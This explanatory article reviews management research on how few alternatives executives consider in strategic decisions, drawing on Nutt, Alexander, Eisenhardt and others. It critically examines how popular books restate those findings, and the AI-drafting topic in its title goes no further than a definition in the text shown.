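# How few alternatives executives consider in strategic decisions, and what follows when AI drafts them

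## What counts as an alternative in a strategic decision?

A strategic decision is a hard-to-reverse choice that commits large resources or sets an organization's direction, such as buying a competitor, closing a hospital department, or entering a foreign market. Management researchers have studied such decisions for more than sixty years, usually by interviewing the people who took part. Some have counted how many courses of action those people weighed before choosing, and the numbers are low. In the best-known studies, by Paul Nutt of Ohio State University, most decision makers considered a single alternative. But "a single alternative" can mean different things depending on what the researcher counted and when.

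### The terms

Nutt and Wilson (2010), in *Crucial Trends and Issues in Strategic Decision Making*, describe strategic decisions as large, expensive and precedent-setting. They add that such decisions rarely have one best solution and often have a series of possible ones, which is why the number of alternatives matters. AcaWiki's *Strategic decision making*, a summary of a 1992 literature review, defines them similarly and adds that top management makes them infrequently and that they affect the organization's survival. Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger (2018), in *Special Issue Introduction*, count an important decision as strategic only if it is interdependent with other decisions the firm is making at the time, with the decisions of other actors, or with later decisions. Buying a competitor would normally qualify on all three grounds, because it uses money that other projects need, other competitors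 respond to it, and it limits what the firm can do afterwards.

In practice people use the word "strategic" loosely, and *Strategy and what it means to be strategic* (2021), a review of the leading journals, treats the confusion as a problem for both research and practice. The confusion also affects the evidence on alternatives. Nutt's *Surprising but true* (1999) presents its 356 cases as the sorts of decisions that managers face day to day. They include mergers and new products, but also an operating-room schedule and the end of a bank's Saturday service. *How to make better decisions*, a popular account of Nutt's work, calls them "important strategic decisions", though some probably would not meet the test that Leiblein and colleagues propose.

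An alternative, or option, is a distinct course of action an organization could choose. Buying a rival and developing a better product are two alternatives, but buying the rival with cash and buying it with shares are two ways to carry out the same one. Researchers disagree on whether the status quo, or carrying on as before, counts as an alternative. In a whether-or-not decision, decision-makers accept or reject one proposal without comparing it with anything else.

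The option list is the set of alternatives that decision-makers receive. The drafter is whoever writes that list, whether a person, a department, an outside adviser or an AI system. In a small firm, the owner may both draft the list and decide. In a large one, a planning department may draft the list for the board, whose decision then depends heavily on the options the department includes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Stop Jumping to Solutions!* observes that most senior executives decide well when they have clear objectives and specific, predefined options, but that executives often settle quickly on a narrow set of options.

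A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes answers, plans and analyses on request. A manager can use one to draft options by describing the situation and asking what the organization could do. The model's answer, edited or not, becomes the option list or its first version.

### The stage that researchers studied least

Most accounts divide a decision into stages. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995), in *Opening up Decision Making*, trace the dominant version to Herbert Simon, who in 1960 proposed a sequence of intelligence (noticing and diagnosing a problem), design (developing possible solutions) and choice (settling on one). Many writers treat evaluation, the comparison of solutions, as a separate stage between design and choice. Suppose a machine-tool manufacturer is losing customers. The sales managers notice the loss, a team develops possible responses,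 the finance department estimates what each would cost and earn, and the board picks one.

Researchers paid the least attention to where alternatives come from. *The Design of Alternatives in Organizational Contexts* (Alexander, 1979) reviewed the research and found a wide literature on how people perceive problems and set goals, and many techniques for evaluating solutions. Even long descriptions of the decision process included only a sentence or two on where the solutions came from. Julian Feldman and Herschel Kanter had made the same complaint in their 1965 review. They wrote that researchers studied how to select the best of the alternatives presented, and assumed that somebody had presented all of them. This concerned Alexander because even a good evaluation technique can only rank the alternatives it is given.

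Twenty-five years after Alexander, Dewett (2004), in *Creativity and strategic management*, still described research that addressed only the alternatives organizations had realized. Alexander may also have overestimated how much researchers had studied the earlier stages. According to Baer, Dirks and Nickerson, practically all theories of strategic decision making assume that somebody has already formulated the problem. If so, researchers neglected two stages, both of which come before a board sees a proposal.

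Managers sometimes skip the design stage as well. Nutt (1986), in *The Conduct of Decision Making*, divides decision making into five stages (formulation, concept development, detailing, evaluation and installation) and describes a type of decision, "appraisal", that omits concept development and detailing. An executive starts with an idea of unknown or disputed value and goes straight to testing it. Some executives tested the idea to find out its value, and others did so to collect arguments against expected opponents. In both cases the evaluation may be thorough, but it covers only one idea.

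### Thought of, evaluated, shown

A researcher can count the alternatives that anyone thought of, those that someone formally evaluated, or those that the drafter showed to the decision-makers. Alexander separates the first two counts in a footnote and expects them to differ significantly wherever people informally drop ideas while still developing them. The three cases in the same paper show how large the difference can be.

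In 1968 a commission under Sir Eustace Roskill set out to choose a site for a third major London airport. It identified 78 possible sites. Its staff cut these to 29 based on surface access, defence and noise, and then to 15 after more detailed cost studies. The commission shortlisted five for a full cost-benefit analysis and recommended one, Cublington, while a dissenting commissioner proposed another, Foulness. The commission clearly considered 78 alternatives at the start, but how many it evaluated is less clear, since 29 sites received some costing and only five received the full analysis. The government ultimately received one recommendation and one dissent.

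The University of Wisconsin case began in 1975, when the state's governor requested a plan to deal with falling enrollment. A university committee spent two days brainstorming and produced 23 proposals for cutting costs and 16 for "creative reinvestment". By the end of the meeting it had kept 20 of them, grouped into nine options, only two of which came from the reinvestment list. The committee dropped some ideas because it could not collect the data within its three-month deadline, and others because members had heard "rumblings" that the governor's office would regard anything that did not save money as a waste of time. Five items went forward for detailed analysis. The university's president then sent the regents a 35-page report, with the committee's work in an appendix that few of them would read. The report mentioned only regional coordination and the sharing of resources with the state's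 vocational colleges, both as matters for further study. The number of initial ideas is uncertain, because Alexander gives 39 in the description of the case and 29 in the discussion, although the research drew on the committee's own minutes.

In American policy on Vietnam between 1961 and 1968, the lists of options were short from the start. Officials never considered more than four options at once, and most of these were versions of gradual escalation. In April 1967 they listed four. One was to continue as before. Two others combined military pressure with pressure for a compromise, and differed only in how optimistic they were about success. The fourth was disengagement, which, in Alexander's account, nobody seriously evaluated. Three would be a fairer count, and the officials themselves soon merged the list to three. They never formally evaluated proposals to neutralize Vietnam from Senator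 Mike Mansfield, Charles de Gaulle and others.

Alexander identifies two ways in which people narrow the set of alternatives. In elimination, they drop an idea. In blending, they alter a more extreme idea until it resembles the acceptable ones, so the list is just as long but covers a smaller range. Alexander concludes that this informal narrowing affected the outcomes in all three cases more than formal evaluation did. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three cases, and Alexander presents the work as a pilot study that does not support generalization. The study also cannot show how often people fail to identify several options, because Alexander chose cases in which they had deliberately done so.

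There is reason to be cautious about any finding that managers considered only one alternative. The political scientist John Steinbruner proposed that in many complex decisions people develop only one alternative at a time to the point of evaluation. Alexander replied that this may understate how many ideas had appeared and disappeared earlier. A manager who thought of six options and informally discarded five can leave the same record as one who thought of only one.

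### One acquisition, four numbers

In the machine-tool manufacturer example, the chief executive wants to buy the rival that is taking the firm's customers. The chief executive and the finance director had discussed buying two other companies, but dropped one because it was too expensive and the other because its owners would not sell. Nobody wrote this down. The finance department analyzes the purchase of the rival, and the board receives a paper recommending it. If the board refuses, the firm will do nothing.

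| What the researcher counts | "Do nothing" left out | "Do nothing" included |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives in the board paper | 1 | 2 |
| Alternatives anyone thought of | 3 | 4 |

Each number is correct under its own rule. A researcher who works from the board paper will record one or two alternatives. The researcher will record four only if the chief executive, when interviewed, remembers the conversation and thinks it worth mentioning. The board faces a whether-or-not decision under every rule in the table, so that description depends less on the choice of rule than the number does.

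Whether the status quo counts as an alternative matters most when comparing studies. IMD's *Rethinking out of the box* describes executives who think of one solution and compare it with the current situation, then cites Nutt's finding that decision makers mostly considered "just one alternative". On this reading, the current situation does not count. If it did, every whether-or-not decision would have two alternatives, and decisions with one alternative would practically disappear from the data. *How to make better decisions* reports a comparison of two alternatives with one at a technology firm. Counting the status quo would make this a comparison of three with two, even though nobody at the firm had done anything differently.

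There are reasonable arguments both for counting the status quo as an alternative and for leaving it out. Carrying on as before is sometimes the best course. The Roskill commission was asked when London would need a new airport, and critics attacked it for neglecting that question. Others later reassessed the timing and the need, which led to the suspension of the whole project, an outcome that was not among the 78 sites. On the other hand, the status quo is nearly always available without any search, so adding it automatically raises every count by one without showing how hard anyone looked. A sensible compromise would be to count the status quo when someone has worked out its consequences. In the example, that would mean forecasting the manufacturer's sales without the purchase.

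### Where a decision begins and ends

All of this assumes that there is a decision to examine, which Langley and colleagues dispute. They define a decision as a commitment to action, and argue that in organizations it is often impossible to say when the commitment occurred, who made it or what it covered. They quote an executive of General Motors: "I frequently don't know when a decision is made in General Motors." They also repeat a story about the managers of another large car company, who hired consultants to find out who in the company had decided to introduce a major new model. Perhaps nobody had, and the car may have resulted from thousands of small steps that began when one person made a clay model and another saw what it implied for the engineering.

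In another of their examples, a company announces that it will build a factory, and the minutes of a board meeting record the decision. The owner may have made up her mind six months earlier, on a visit to the site. A researcher who begins with the board meeting will find one proposal and an approval, because any other sites or plans would have been considered before the visit. It is also unclear what the company decided. The managers may have understood the approval as a minor question of location, in which case the alternatives were other locations, or as a commitment to expand into a larger market, in which case the alternatives included not expanding. Similarly, the Roskill commission had 78 alternatives for where to build an airport but only one for what to do about London's air traffic, which was to build the airport.

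Decisions also recur and overlap. Du Pont, the chemical company, considered and rejected a structure of separate divisions three times before adopting one in 1921. Langley and colleagues therefore prefer to study "issue streams", concerns that persist for years and occasionally produce an action. The number of alternatives counted can depend on whether the unit is a single decision or an issue stream. Suppose the machine-tool manufacturer considers and rejects a price cut in March and a new product in June, then buys its rival in October. This could be counted as three whether-or-not decisions or as one decision with three alternatives.

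Selection is also a problem. Langley and colleagues point out that researchers favor decisions that leave tangible evidence, of which computer equipment purchases are the most popular, and organizations bureaucratic enough to keep the records. They also cite the concern that people interviewed afterwards remember events as more logical and orderly than they were. The overall effect on the number of alternatives is hard to judge, because formal approval procedures may make decisions look more like whether-or-not decisions than they were, while orderly memories may add alternatives that nobody took seriously at the time.

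Counting alternatives can still be useful despite the objection. Langley and colleagues consider research that isolates single decisions more incomplete than wrong, since it describes a small part of practice but is presented as capturing all of it. If a researcher draws the boundaries of every decision in the same way, comparing decisions with more and fewer alternatives can be informative. The absolute numbers are less reliable, because a different starting date or a broader question could change them even if the managers had behaved exactly the same.

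## How many alternatives did Paul Nutt's studies find?

Most popular claims about how few alternatives executives consider come from accounts of decisions that Paul Nutt collected from American and Canadian organizations over about twenty years. In 1999 Nutt reported that managers had used multiple options in fewer than 20 percent of 356 decisions. Popular books and articles more often give 29 percent, which they attribute to a 1993 study of 168 decisions. By either figure, a large majority of the decisions had a single alternative. But the two figures probably come from different ways of counting, and some writers who repeat them have changed what the figures describe.

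### How Nutt reconstructed a decision

For each case, a senior executive suggested a decision. According to Ohio State University's *Effective Decision-Making Tactics* (1998), a press release about the research, the executive also named two people who knew the decision well and were responsible for carrying it out. Nutt adds in the 1999 article that the executive had usually made the decision and so became the main informant. Nutt interviewed the decision maker and one of the others separately, asking each to list the steps in order. He then wrote a summary, which both informants corrected until it matched their memory. In a further interview, the decision maker amended it to account for documents and the other person's version. Nutt kept a case only if the two accounts agreed and gave enough detail to show what had happened.

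In the 1986 article, Nutt estimates that this work took about 20 hours per case. At that time he placed each account in a grid that divided every stage of the decision into searching, combining the results, and analyzing them. After seven years he had usable grids for 73 cases and usable records of the dealings between managers and their staff for 84. He had yet to classify about fifty more cases.

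To find patterns, Nutt wrote a short summary of each case and sorted the summaries into piles with similar steps. He calls the recurring ways of handling a stage "tactics". For the 1999 article, a colleague repeated the sorting and agreed with him in 90 percent of cases. That is good agreement on the sorting, but the colleague worked from Nutt's summaries and could not have noticed an alternative that a summary left out.

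Nutt measured success mainly by whether the organization used the decision. He asked the two people who had helped carry it out, and asked again two years after implementation began. A decision had "sustained use" if it was still in use after two years, and "full use" if the organization was still using all of it. If a hospital buys a scheduling system for ten clinics and only three use it two years later, the decision has sustained use but not full use.

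### Copying, buying and inventing

Nutt's early studies classified decisions by where the solution came from, but did not report how many alternatives each decision had. In 83 percent of the cases in the 1986 article, executives settled early on the features of a concrete solution. Nutt writes that they preferred and often demanded a tangible idea because they found uncertainty hard to tolerate. He found "nothing remotely resembling" the textbook sequence of defining a problem, generating alternatives, refining them and choosing one.

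In 20 percent of all cases, executives copied a practice from one organization or work unit they admired, sometimes by hiring the person who had installed it there. In another 6 percent, they combined the best features of several. In 30 percent, they bought a ready-made solution from a vendor or consultant. In 7 percent, they described a need to people they trusted and adopted the first workable idea they received, without evaluating it. They tried to create something new, a process Nutt calls "nova", in only about 15 percent of cases. Even then, outside consultants tended to propose corrections to the existing system, perhaps because they were afraid of offending the client.

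The 83 percent includes decisions with more than one alternative, since some of the executives who bought solutions collected several competing packages and studied them at length. But among those who thought they already knew what to look for, two-thirds dealt with a single supplier. Nutt remarks that architects and auditors seemed to cultivate "consultant loyalty" much as advertisers cultivate brand loyalty.

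Alternatives are also hard to count when the decision is a purchase. A hospital that asks five manufacturers to bid for the same scanner has five offers, but may have considered only one course of action, buying a scanner.

### From 168 decisions to 356

As the collection grew, Nutt used it to study one stage of decision making at a time. In *The Formulation Processes and Tactics Used in Organizational Decision-Making*, Nutt (1993) examined how managers defined what they were deciding in 163 cases. His study of 168 decisions, *The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making*, came out the same year and later became famous. It examined where managers got their solutions. Managers often imposed a fully developed idea but seldom succeeded with it. Combining practices from several sources worked best, but few managers did it. Designing a new solution worked better when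 managers sought multiple alternatives and when the matter was urgent.

Nutt's 1998 paper *How Decision Makers Evaluate Alternatives and the Influence of Complexity* covers 317 strategic decisions. It measures a decision's complexity by the number of alternatives, the number of criteria, and how difficult the evaluation seemed. If decisions with more alternatives are also more complex, then the single-option and multiple-option decisions in his other studies differ in more than how hard managers searched for alternatives.

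Of the 356 decisions in the 1999 article, 41 percent came from nonprofit organizations such as hospitals, 35 percent from companies and 23 percent from public agencies. These figures are from the article's table; its text says that companies supplied about half. Top executives made roughly two-thirds of the decisions and middle managers the rest. Nutt reports that the results varied little between types of organization or decision.

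Managers set the direction of a decision in one of four ways:

| How managers set the direction | Cases | Share of decisions | Sustained use | Full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a ready-made idea | 131 | 37% | 56% | 42% |
| Defined a problem and analyzed it | 92 | 26% | 55% | 44% |
| Set an objective | 107 | 30% | 70% | 58% |
| Intervened to show a need for change | 26 | 7% | 96% | 92% |

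One air conditioner manufacturer started with a ready-made idea. During an energy crisis, another firm offered it a license for a solar heat pump on the condition that it develop a missing part. The company tried for eight years but never found a suitable material for the part. The chief executive did not look for a design without that part or for another way to heat and cool homes efficiently, and nobody checked whether the pump would increase sales. The project ended when energy prices fell.

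Managers who began by defining a problem did no better. An Ohio agency had a growing backlog of appeals over social security benefits, and its managers decided to group similar claims and process them together without asking why there were so many. The director eventually came across a loophole in the law that had accidentally loosened the eligibility rules, and the legislature closed it. Nutt argues that defining a problem limits the search for solutions. Managers who decide they have an advertising problem look only for advertising solutions.

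An objective states a result and leaves the means open. When an insurer threatened to cut its payments to a hospital, the chief executive set a target for reducing costs and let department heads work out how to meet it. Intervention takes more preparation. The manager compares the organization's performance with that of respected organizations, shows the gap to key people, and mentions some ideas as possibilities. One board of directors compared its duties with those of similar boards and found that it was too involved in daily operations.

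Nutt groups the first two approaches as "imposition", because managers who used them fixed on a solution early and considered no others. They account for 223 decisions, or 63 percent. Organizations sustained 55 percent of these and kept 41 percent in full use. In the other 133 decisions, managers set a direction first and then looked for options, which Nutt calls "discovery". He later returned to the distinction in a study of 202 decisions, *Investigating the success of decision making processes*, where he describes discovery as the process the advice literature recommends.

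Discovery did not always produce more than one option. A manager could set an open objective, ask the staff for a design that met it, and receive only one. Managers copied existing practices in 46 of the 133 discovery decisions, and in 25 of those they used a single organization as their model. They searched the market in 43 and designed something new in 44. Managers used multiple options in fewer than 20 percent of all 356 decisions, or at most 71, so at least 62 of the 133 discovery decisions must have ended up with one option, even though the managers had not started with a solution.

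Some of the best results come from very few cases. Managers who searched the market repeatedly, using what they learned in one round to write the requirements for the next, had no failures, but there were only nine of them. The 1993 study had found that repeated searching did well when decisions were unimportant, there was little urgency and staff support was good, conditions that would help almost any method.

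The rates in the 1999 article also conflict in places. Organizations sustained about 75 percent of the 133 discovery decisions according to the rates for objectives and intervention, but about 66 percent according to the rates for copying, searching and designing. Combining practices from several organizations has a full-use rate of 78 percent but a sustained-use rate of 71 percent, although any decision in full use after two years should also count as sustained. Nutt also writes that intervention cut the length of the process "by 300 percent", which is impossible. Discovery still did better than imposition, since even 66 percent is well above imposition's 55, but differences of a few points between tactics should carry little weight.

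Nutt reports his result on alternatives in two sentences. Managers used multiple options in less than 20 percent of their decisions, and when they did, success rates rose from 56 to 70 percent. He does not say which measure of success this is, and it seems to be neither of his main two. Those figures imply an overall success rate between 56 and 59 percent, but the article's overall rates are 62 percent for sustained use and 50 percent for full use. Nutt may have used another measure or left out some of the cases. The figures 56 and 70 are also the sustained-use rates for ready-made ideas and for objectives, which may be a coincidence.

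### Where the popular figures come from

The best-known version of Nutt's findings comes from *Decisive*, a 2013 book on decision making by Chip and Dan Heath. According to Samuel Thomas Davies' *Decisive Summary*, the book reports that only 29 percent of the teams in Nutt's 168 decisions considered more than one alternative, and that "whether or not" decisions failed 52 percent of the time over the long term, compared with 32 percent of decisions with two or more alternatives. The book's endnotes, in Heath Brothers' *Next Steps* (2013), cite a table in the 1993 study of solution ideas for the failure rates. Many readers would expect the 1999 article to be the source, because it is the most accessible of Nutt's papers and the endnotes also cite it, but it contains neither the 29 percent figure nor the failure rates.

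The share of decisions with more than one alternative was 29 percent in the study of 168 decisions and under 20 percent in the study of 356. A change in the counting seems more likely to explain the gap than a difference in the later cases. The Heaths write of alternatives that teams "considered", while Nutt in 1999 writes of options that managers "used" and "developed". An executive who mentions a second possibility and drops it after ten minutes has considered it without developing it. If all 168 decisions are among the 356, about 49 of them had more than one alternative, which leaves at most 22 among the other 188, or 12 percent. A fall from 29 to 12 percent would be steep in a collection that one researcher built with one method.

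Chip Heath gives a different version in McKinsey Quarterly's *Making great decisions* (2013), an interview about the book. He says that leadership teams consider exactly one alternative in 70 percent of all important strategic decisions. This figure appears to be 100 minus the 29 percent, rounded. Heath applies it to all important strategic decisions, but the 29 percent describes 168 decisions that executives suggested to a researcher. He also says that a second alternative made success six times more likely. That finding comes from a separate study of a German technology firm, though a reader could easily credit it to Nutt.

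In strategy+business' *Smarter executive decision making is within reach*, Dan Heath says that "only 29 percent of organizations" looked at a second alternative before an important strategic choice. Heath refers to organizations, but Nutt studied individual decisions that executives had picked out. Heath's wording makes single-option decisions sound like a fixed habit of seven organizations in ten, though an organization that weighed one alternative in the decision it offered Nutt may have weighed four in the next.

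The 15 percent figure has a different origin. Johnson (2018), in the *New York Times* essay *How to Make a Big Decision*, attributes it to Nutt's first study, a 1984 study of 78 decisions. Johnson writes that the decision makers actively looked for a new option beyond the initial choices in only 15 percent of them. The 1986 article, from the same period and with a similar number of cases, has the same percentage for the nova process, in which executives tried to invent a solution. If Johnson's figure refers to that process, the wording is too broad, because executives who asked vendors for proposals or visited other hospitals were also looking beyond their initial choices. The nearest equivalent in the 1999 article, designing a new solution, accounts for 12 percent.

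Johnson also reports that participants who considered one alternative "ultimately judged their decision a failure" more than half the time, while those who considered at least two felt they had succeeded in two-thirds of cases. These are almost certainly the same 52 and 32 percent failure rates, but Johnson presents them as the decision makers' own opinions. The 1993 study did measure the merit of decisions as well as their adoption, but the Heaths' phrase "over the long term" suggests that the failure rates concern sustained adoption, which is about what the organization did rather than what the decision makers thought.

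The 1993 and 1999 comparisons agree fairly well. With more than one alternative, the failure rate falls from 52 to 32 percent in the first and from 44 to 30 percent in the second. The two are probably not independent, because the later collection likely includes many of the earlier cases. If the 168 decisions in the 1993 comparison are treated as a random sample, the difference in failure rates could be anywhere from about 4 to 36 percentage points, and the 1999 difference is about as uncertain. Neither comparison establishes whether the extra alternatives caused the better results.

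### What the success measure misses

The 1999 article's title claims that half of all decisions in organizations fail, which is true only by the stricter measure. Organizations kept 50 percent of the decisions in full use but sustained 62 percent, so 38 percent failed by the looser measure. The university's 1998 press release gives a 37 percent failure rate for a slightly larger set of 376 decisions.

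By either measure, a bad decision that stays in use counts as a success. Nutt treats a merger as successful if the companies completed it, and a new information system as a failure if the organization kept using the old one. Quaker Oats announced in November 1994 that it would buy Snapple, a drinks company. In March 1997 it agreed to sell Snapple at a loss, for $300 million, and one assessment at the time was that Quaker had paid a billion dollars too much. The Heaths use the purchase as a warning against whether-or-not decisions, drawing mostly on an analysis Nutt published in 2004. Yet the purchase counts as a success by the rules of the 1999 article, because Quaker completed the deal and still owned Snapple two years later.

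The measure also counts some sensible decisions as failures, because organizations may abandon them when circumstances change or employees resist. Nutt describes a firm that tried to make its departments use an information system developed by a subsidiary. One department fed the system false data until it malfunctioned, then cited the malfunctions as proof that the design was faulty, and the firm gave up. Nutt comments that decisions managers tried to force on people usually failed whatever their merits. He found that 35 percent of the decisions that managers announced by edict were in full use after two years, compared with 73 percent of those in which the people affected had taken part. Much of this difference may reflect how willing people were to cooperate rather than how good the decisions were.

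A measure based on use cannot separate the two reasons Nutt gives for why multiple options help, which complicates the finding on alternatives in particular. Managers can combine the best features of several options into a better one, and they can show that their preferred option compares well with the others. The first would improve the decision. The second would mainly make it easier to defend, so people would be more likely to accept it and keep using it even if the manager would have chosen it anyway.

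Nutt still had reasons for choosing use as his measure. It is easier to verify than profit, which many of the nonprofit and public organizations did not seek, and it requires less judgment than a rating. He also collected ratings of each decision's value and reports in a note that use tended to rise with these ratings. This gives the measure some support, but the raters had been responsible for carrying out the decisions and may have been reluctant to call them worthless.

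### Whose decisions, and whose memories

Executives chose which decisions to offer, usually from among their own, so the sample was not random. They may have preferred decisions that were interesting or reflected well on them. Between 38 and 50 percent of the decisions failed, so executives did not offer only successes. It is harder to know whether they favored decisions with few alternatives. An executive might think first of a merger or new product that somebody championed from the start, because it makes a better story than a choice among six similar suppliers.

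Nutt's requirement that informants agree removed unreliable accounts, but it may also have removed decisions that were still in dispute. Two executives are more likely to disagree about what happened when each had supported a different proposal, so the true share of decisions with more than one alternative may be somewhat higher than Nutt found.

Nutt's figures also depend on informants' memories. He regarded distortion and forgetting as the most common errors in reconstructing events, and he used second informants and documents to limit them. He also asked for current decisions and recorded the steps before the two-year check, so informants could not adjust their accounts to fit the final result. These precautions work well for formal steps such as a request for proposals or a site visit, but less well for an idea that came up in one conversation and went no further. Nutt's figures are therefore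 a better guide to how many alternatives managers developed than to how many they thought of.

The decisions are also old. Nutt began collecting them around 1980, when looking for options meant visiting other organizations, reading trade publications or writing to vendors. Managers told him they copied a single organization because it was practical and saved money, and avoided wider searches because they felt short of time.

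## What do other companies and boards show?

Nutt collected all the decisions behind the familiar figures himself, so it matters whether other researchers found the same pattern. Three other studies counted alternatives at a German technology company, eight microcomputer firms, and the boards of eleven Israeli companies. Decision-makers did not commonly choose among more than four alternatives in any of them. The share of decisions with only one alternative ranged from zero at the microcomputer firms to about 99 percent at the Israeli boards. Much of that variation comes from differences in how the researchers counted.

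### Eighty-three decisions at a German company

The claim that a second alternative makes success six times more likely comes from Gemünden and Hauschildt's *Number of alternatives and efficiency in different types of top-management decisions* (1985). They followed 83 decisions that one company's managers made over 18 months. About eight years later, the company's management rated the outcomes.

This design has some advantages over Nutt's. Following a company for a fixed period makes it harder for executives to report only their most memorable decisions, and after eight years most of the consequences should be visible. But all 83 decisions came from the same company. Chip Heath says in McKinsey Quarterly that the managers were also judging their own decisions, though he gives the gap between decision and judgment as ten years, not eight.

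The statistics reported from the paper compare three options with two, although Heath and strategy+business both present the finding as a comparison of two with one. Decisions with three options had 16.7 times the odds of being rated "very good" and 7.7 times the odds of being rated at least "satisfactory".

Gemünden and Hauschildt probably counted the status quo as an option, while popular writers leave it out. That would explain both "two against one" and why the reported comparisons start at two options.

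"Six times" and "16.7 times" can also describe the same result, because Heath compares percentages and the paper's ratio compares odds. The odds of a "very good" rating are the number of decisions that received it divided by the number that did not. If 20 of 100 decisions are rated very good, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 60 of 100 are, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The percentage triples between these two cases, while the odds increase sixfold.

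If both published ratios describe the same decisions, they imply that about 11 percent of the two-option decisions and 68 percent of the three-option decisions were rated very good.

The size of the difference is uncertain because the sample is small. Assuming that 79 of the decisions had two or three options, split evenly between two and three, the true odds ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 55, even if those decisions were a random sample. At this company, decisions with three options almost certainly got better ratings than those with two, but that is no reason to expect a sixfold difference elsewhere.

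Decisions with four options did worse, and Gemünden and Hauschildt concluded that more options may not always be better. But *Quantity of choices and quality of decision making*, a set of online notes on the paper, points out that there were only four such decisions, too few for a statistical judgment, and that all four concerned highly complex problems. That complexity could explain both the longer lists and the lower ratings. According to the notes, the number of questions managers asked during the discussion made no significant difference to decision quality.

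If the status quo was one of the four options, managers at this company compared three real proposals in four of the 83 decisions, or about 5 percent.

### Ten decisions at eight computer makers

In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) studied how some executive teams at microcomputer firms decided faster than others in 1984 and 1985, when IBM had just entered the market and the technology was changing quickly. She found that the faster teams considered more alternatives, although earlier researchers had generally expected more alternatives to slow a decision down.

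Eisenhardt and her colleagues interviewed all 53 members of the firms' top management teams, asking what had happened and when rather than what people thought of it. They studied one or two decisions per firm, chosen from recent or ongoing ones the chief executive had named. A decision began with the first deliberate action, such as scheduling a meeting, and ended when the firm committed to act. The firms' names are pseudonyms.

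| Firm | Decision | Alternatives | Timing | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zap | Alliance | 4 | At the same time | 3 |
| Forefront | New product | 3 (one is the status quo) | At the same time | 2 |
| Promise | Strategy | 3 (one is the status quo) | At the same time | 4 |
| Triumph | Strategy | 4 | At the same time | 1.5 |
| Triumph | New product | 2 | At the same time | 1.5 |
| Omicron | Whether to change strategy | 2 | At the same time | 12 |
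| Omicron | Which new strategy | 2 | At the same time | 6 |
| Neutron | Alliance | 2 | One after the other | 12 |
| Alpha | New product | 2 | One after the other | 12 |
| Presidential | New product | 2 | One after the other | 18 |

Eisenhardt classes the first four firms as fast and the other four as slow. She gives an average duration of 2.8 months for the fast firms and 14 months for the slow ones, although the ten durations in the table average 2.4 and 12 months. The fast firms considered 3.2 alternatives per decision on average, and the slow firms considered exactly two every time.

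The difference in numbers is less reliable than it looks because part of it comes from counting the status quo as an alternative. If the status quo is excluded, Forefront and Promise each had two alternatives, the same as every slow firm, and the fast firms' average falls to 2.8. All of the remaining difference comes from two decisions, Zap's alliance and Triumph's strategy. One of Triumph's four alternatives was to refine its current strategy, which is close to the status quo.

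The fast and slow firms differed more clearly in when they considered their alternatives. Every fast firm considered its alternatives during overlapping periods, while three of the four slow firms took up a second alternative only after the first had failed. The fourth slow firm, Omicron, compared two alternatives at once in both of its decisions, but took a year for one and six months for the other. Its executives had spent about six months forecasting technical trends, and one of them said consensus was very important there.

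None of the ten decisions had only one alternative, which seems to contradict Nutt. But Eisenhardt recorded every distinct alternative that any executive mentioned, so her count would include ideas that a summary of the main steps might leave out. It could even include ideas that nobody wanted. A vice president at Promise said that team members sometimes proposed an alternative they did not support, to get different options into the open.

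The count for the slow firms also depends on counting a long series of events as one decision. Alpha's chief executive worked alone on a single product for almost a year, then presented it to a team that unanimously opposed it. The executives considered another product only after that. A researcher who had visited Alpha a month before the presentation would have found one alternative. Neutron considered an alliance only when its own product was badly delayed, and a researcher could easily count this as two whether-or-not decisions.

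### How comparing in parallel can save time

Eisenhardt offers four reasons why looking at more alternatives takes less time. The simplest is that people find it hard to judge an alternative on its own. Someone buying a car, for example, learns what is good or bad about it by looking at several. Executives with only one proposal can keep analyzing it without becoming more confident that it is the right one.

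Executives who pursue several alternatives are also less personally invested in each. Psychologists have found that people who have put effort into a course of action tend to continue with it after bad news, which is known as escalation of commitment. A team with other options can accept the bad news and change course sooner.

Having a fallback helped Zap. It expected to run short of cash, so it negotiated with several potential alliance partners while looking into bank loans, venture capital and going public. When its preferred partner left the negotiations, the president quickly made a deal with the second choice. Zap also had a line of credit and was ready to sell shares to the public if that deal failed. Presidential, by contrast, explored one product for nine months, and when that fell through, it spent another five months looking for a new one.

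The last reason is that the fast teams analyzed several alternatives quickly, while the slow teams often analyzed a single one in depth. A team that spends two weeks on each of three proposals will finish long before a team that spends nine months on one. The speed depends on keeping each analysis short, since three nine-month analyses would save no time unless different people could do them at the same time.

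The saving also depends on how often first choices fail. Suppose investigating an alternative takes four months and half of all first choices fail. A firm that investigates one at a time needs four months if the first succeeds and eight if it fails, or six on average. A firm that investigates two at once needs four months either way but always pays for two investigations. If the first choice nearly always works, the second investigation is mostly wasted.

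The fast firms had other habits that could explain their speed. They followed current figures on orders, cash and inventory closely, and their chief executives relied on an experienced adviser. Omicron's adviser was much less experienced. With only eight firms, Eisenhardt could not separate the effect of the alternatives from the effects of these habits. She also derived her propositions from the same cases she used to support them. Still, the Zap and Presidential cases show fairly clearly how a second alternative can save months when the first falls through.

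### What reached eleven boards

Boards of directors usually see a decision later than executives do, after someone has prepared a proposal. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, analyzed the complete minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at companies in which the Israeli government held shares. The minutes cover one year per company between 2007 and 2009 and fill 4,758 pages. They record what each participant said and, unlike interviews, do not depend on anyone's memory.

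The boards received a single option on 99 percent of the issues they discussed. These issues included 2,459 decisions and updates, and directors do not have to choose anything when they receive an update, such as a project's progress report. Counting updates could therefore have made the boards' choices look narrower than they were.

An earlier version of the study, Schwartz-Ziv's *The Theory and Practice of Boards*, reports results for the 1,422 decisions alone. On average, a company's board received two or more alternatives in 0.99 percent of its decisions. The highest figure for any company was 4.55 percent. The median was zero, so at least six of the eleven boards went a year without receiving two or more alternatives for any decision.

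The average gives each company equal weight, however many decisions its board made, so it doesn't give an exact number of decisions. If the companies were roughly similar, boards had a choice between alternatives in about 14 of the 1,422 decisions.

The decisions listed by topic in the earlier version of Schwartz-Ziv's paper add up to 1,422, or 58 percent of all items. Updates were in the majority only for business issues, where they made up two-thirds of the items. One passage in the same version swaps the totals, giving 1,422 updates and 1,037 decisions. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), a summary for general readers by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), also reverses the order, describing boards as more likely to receive updates than to make decisions.

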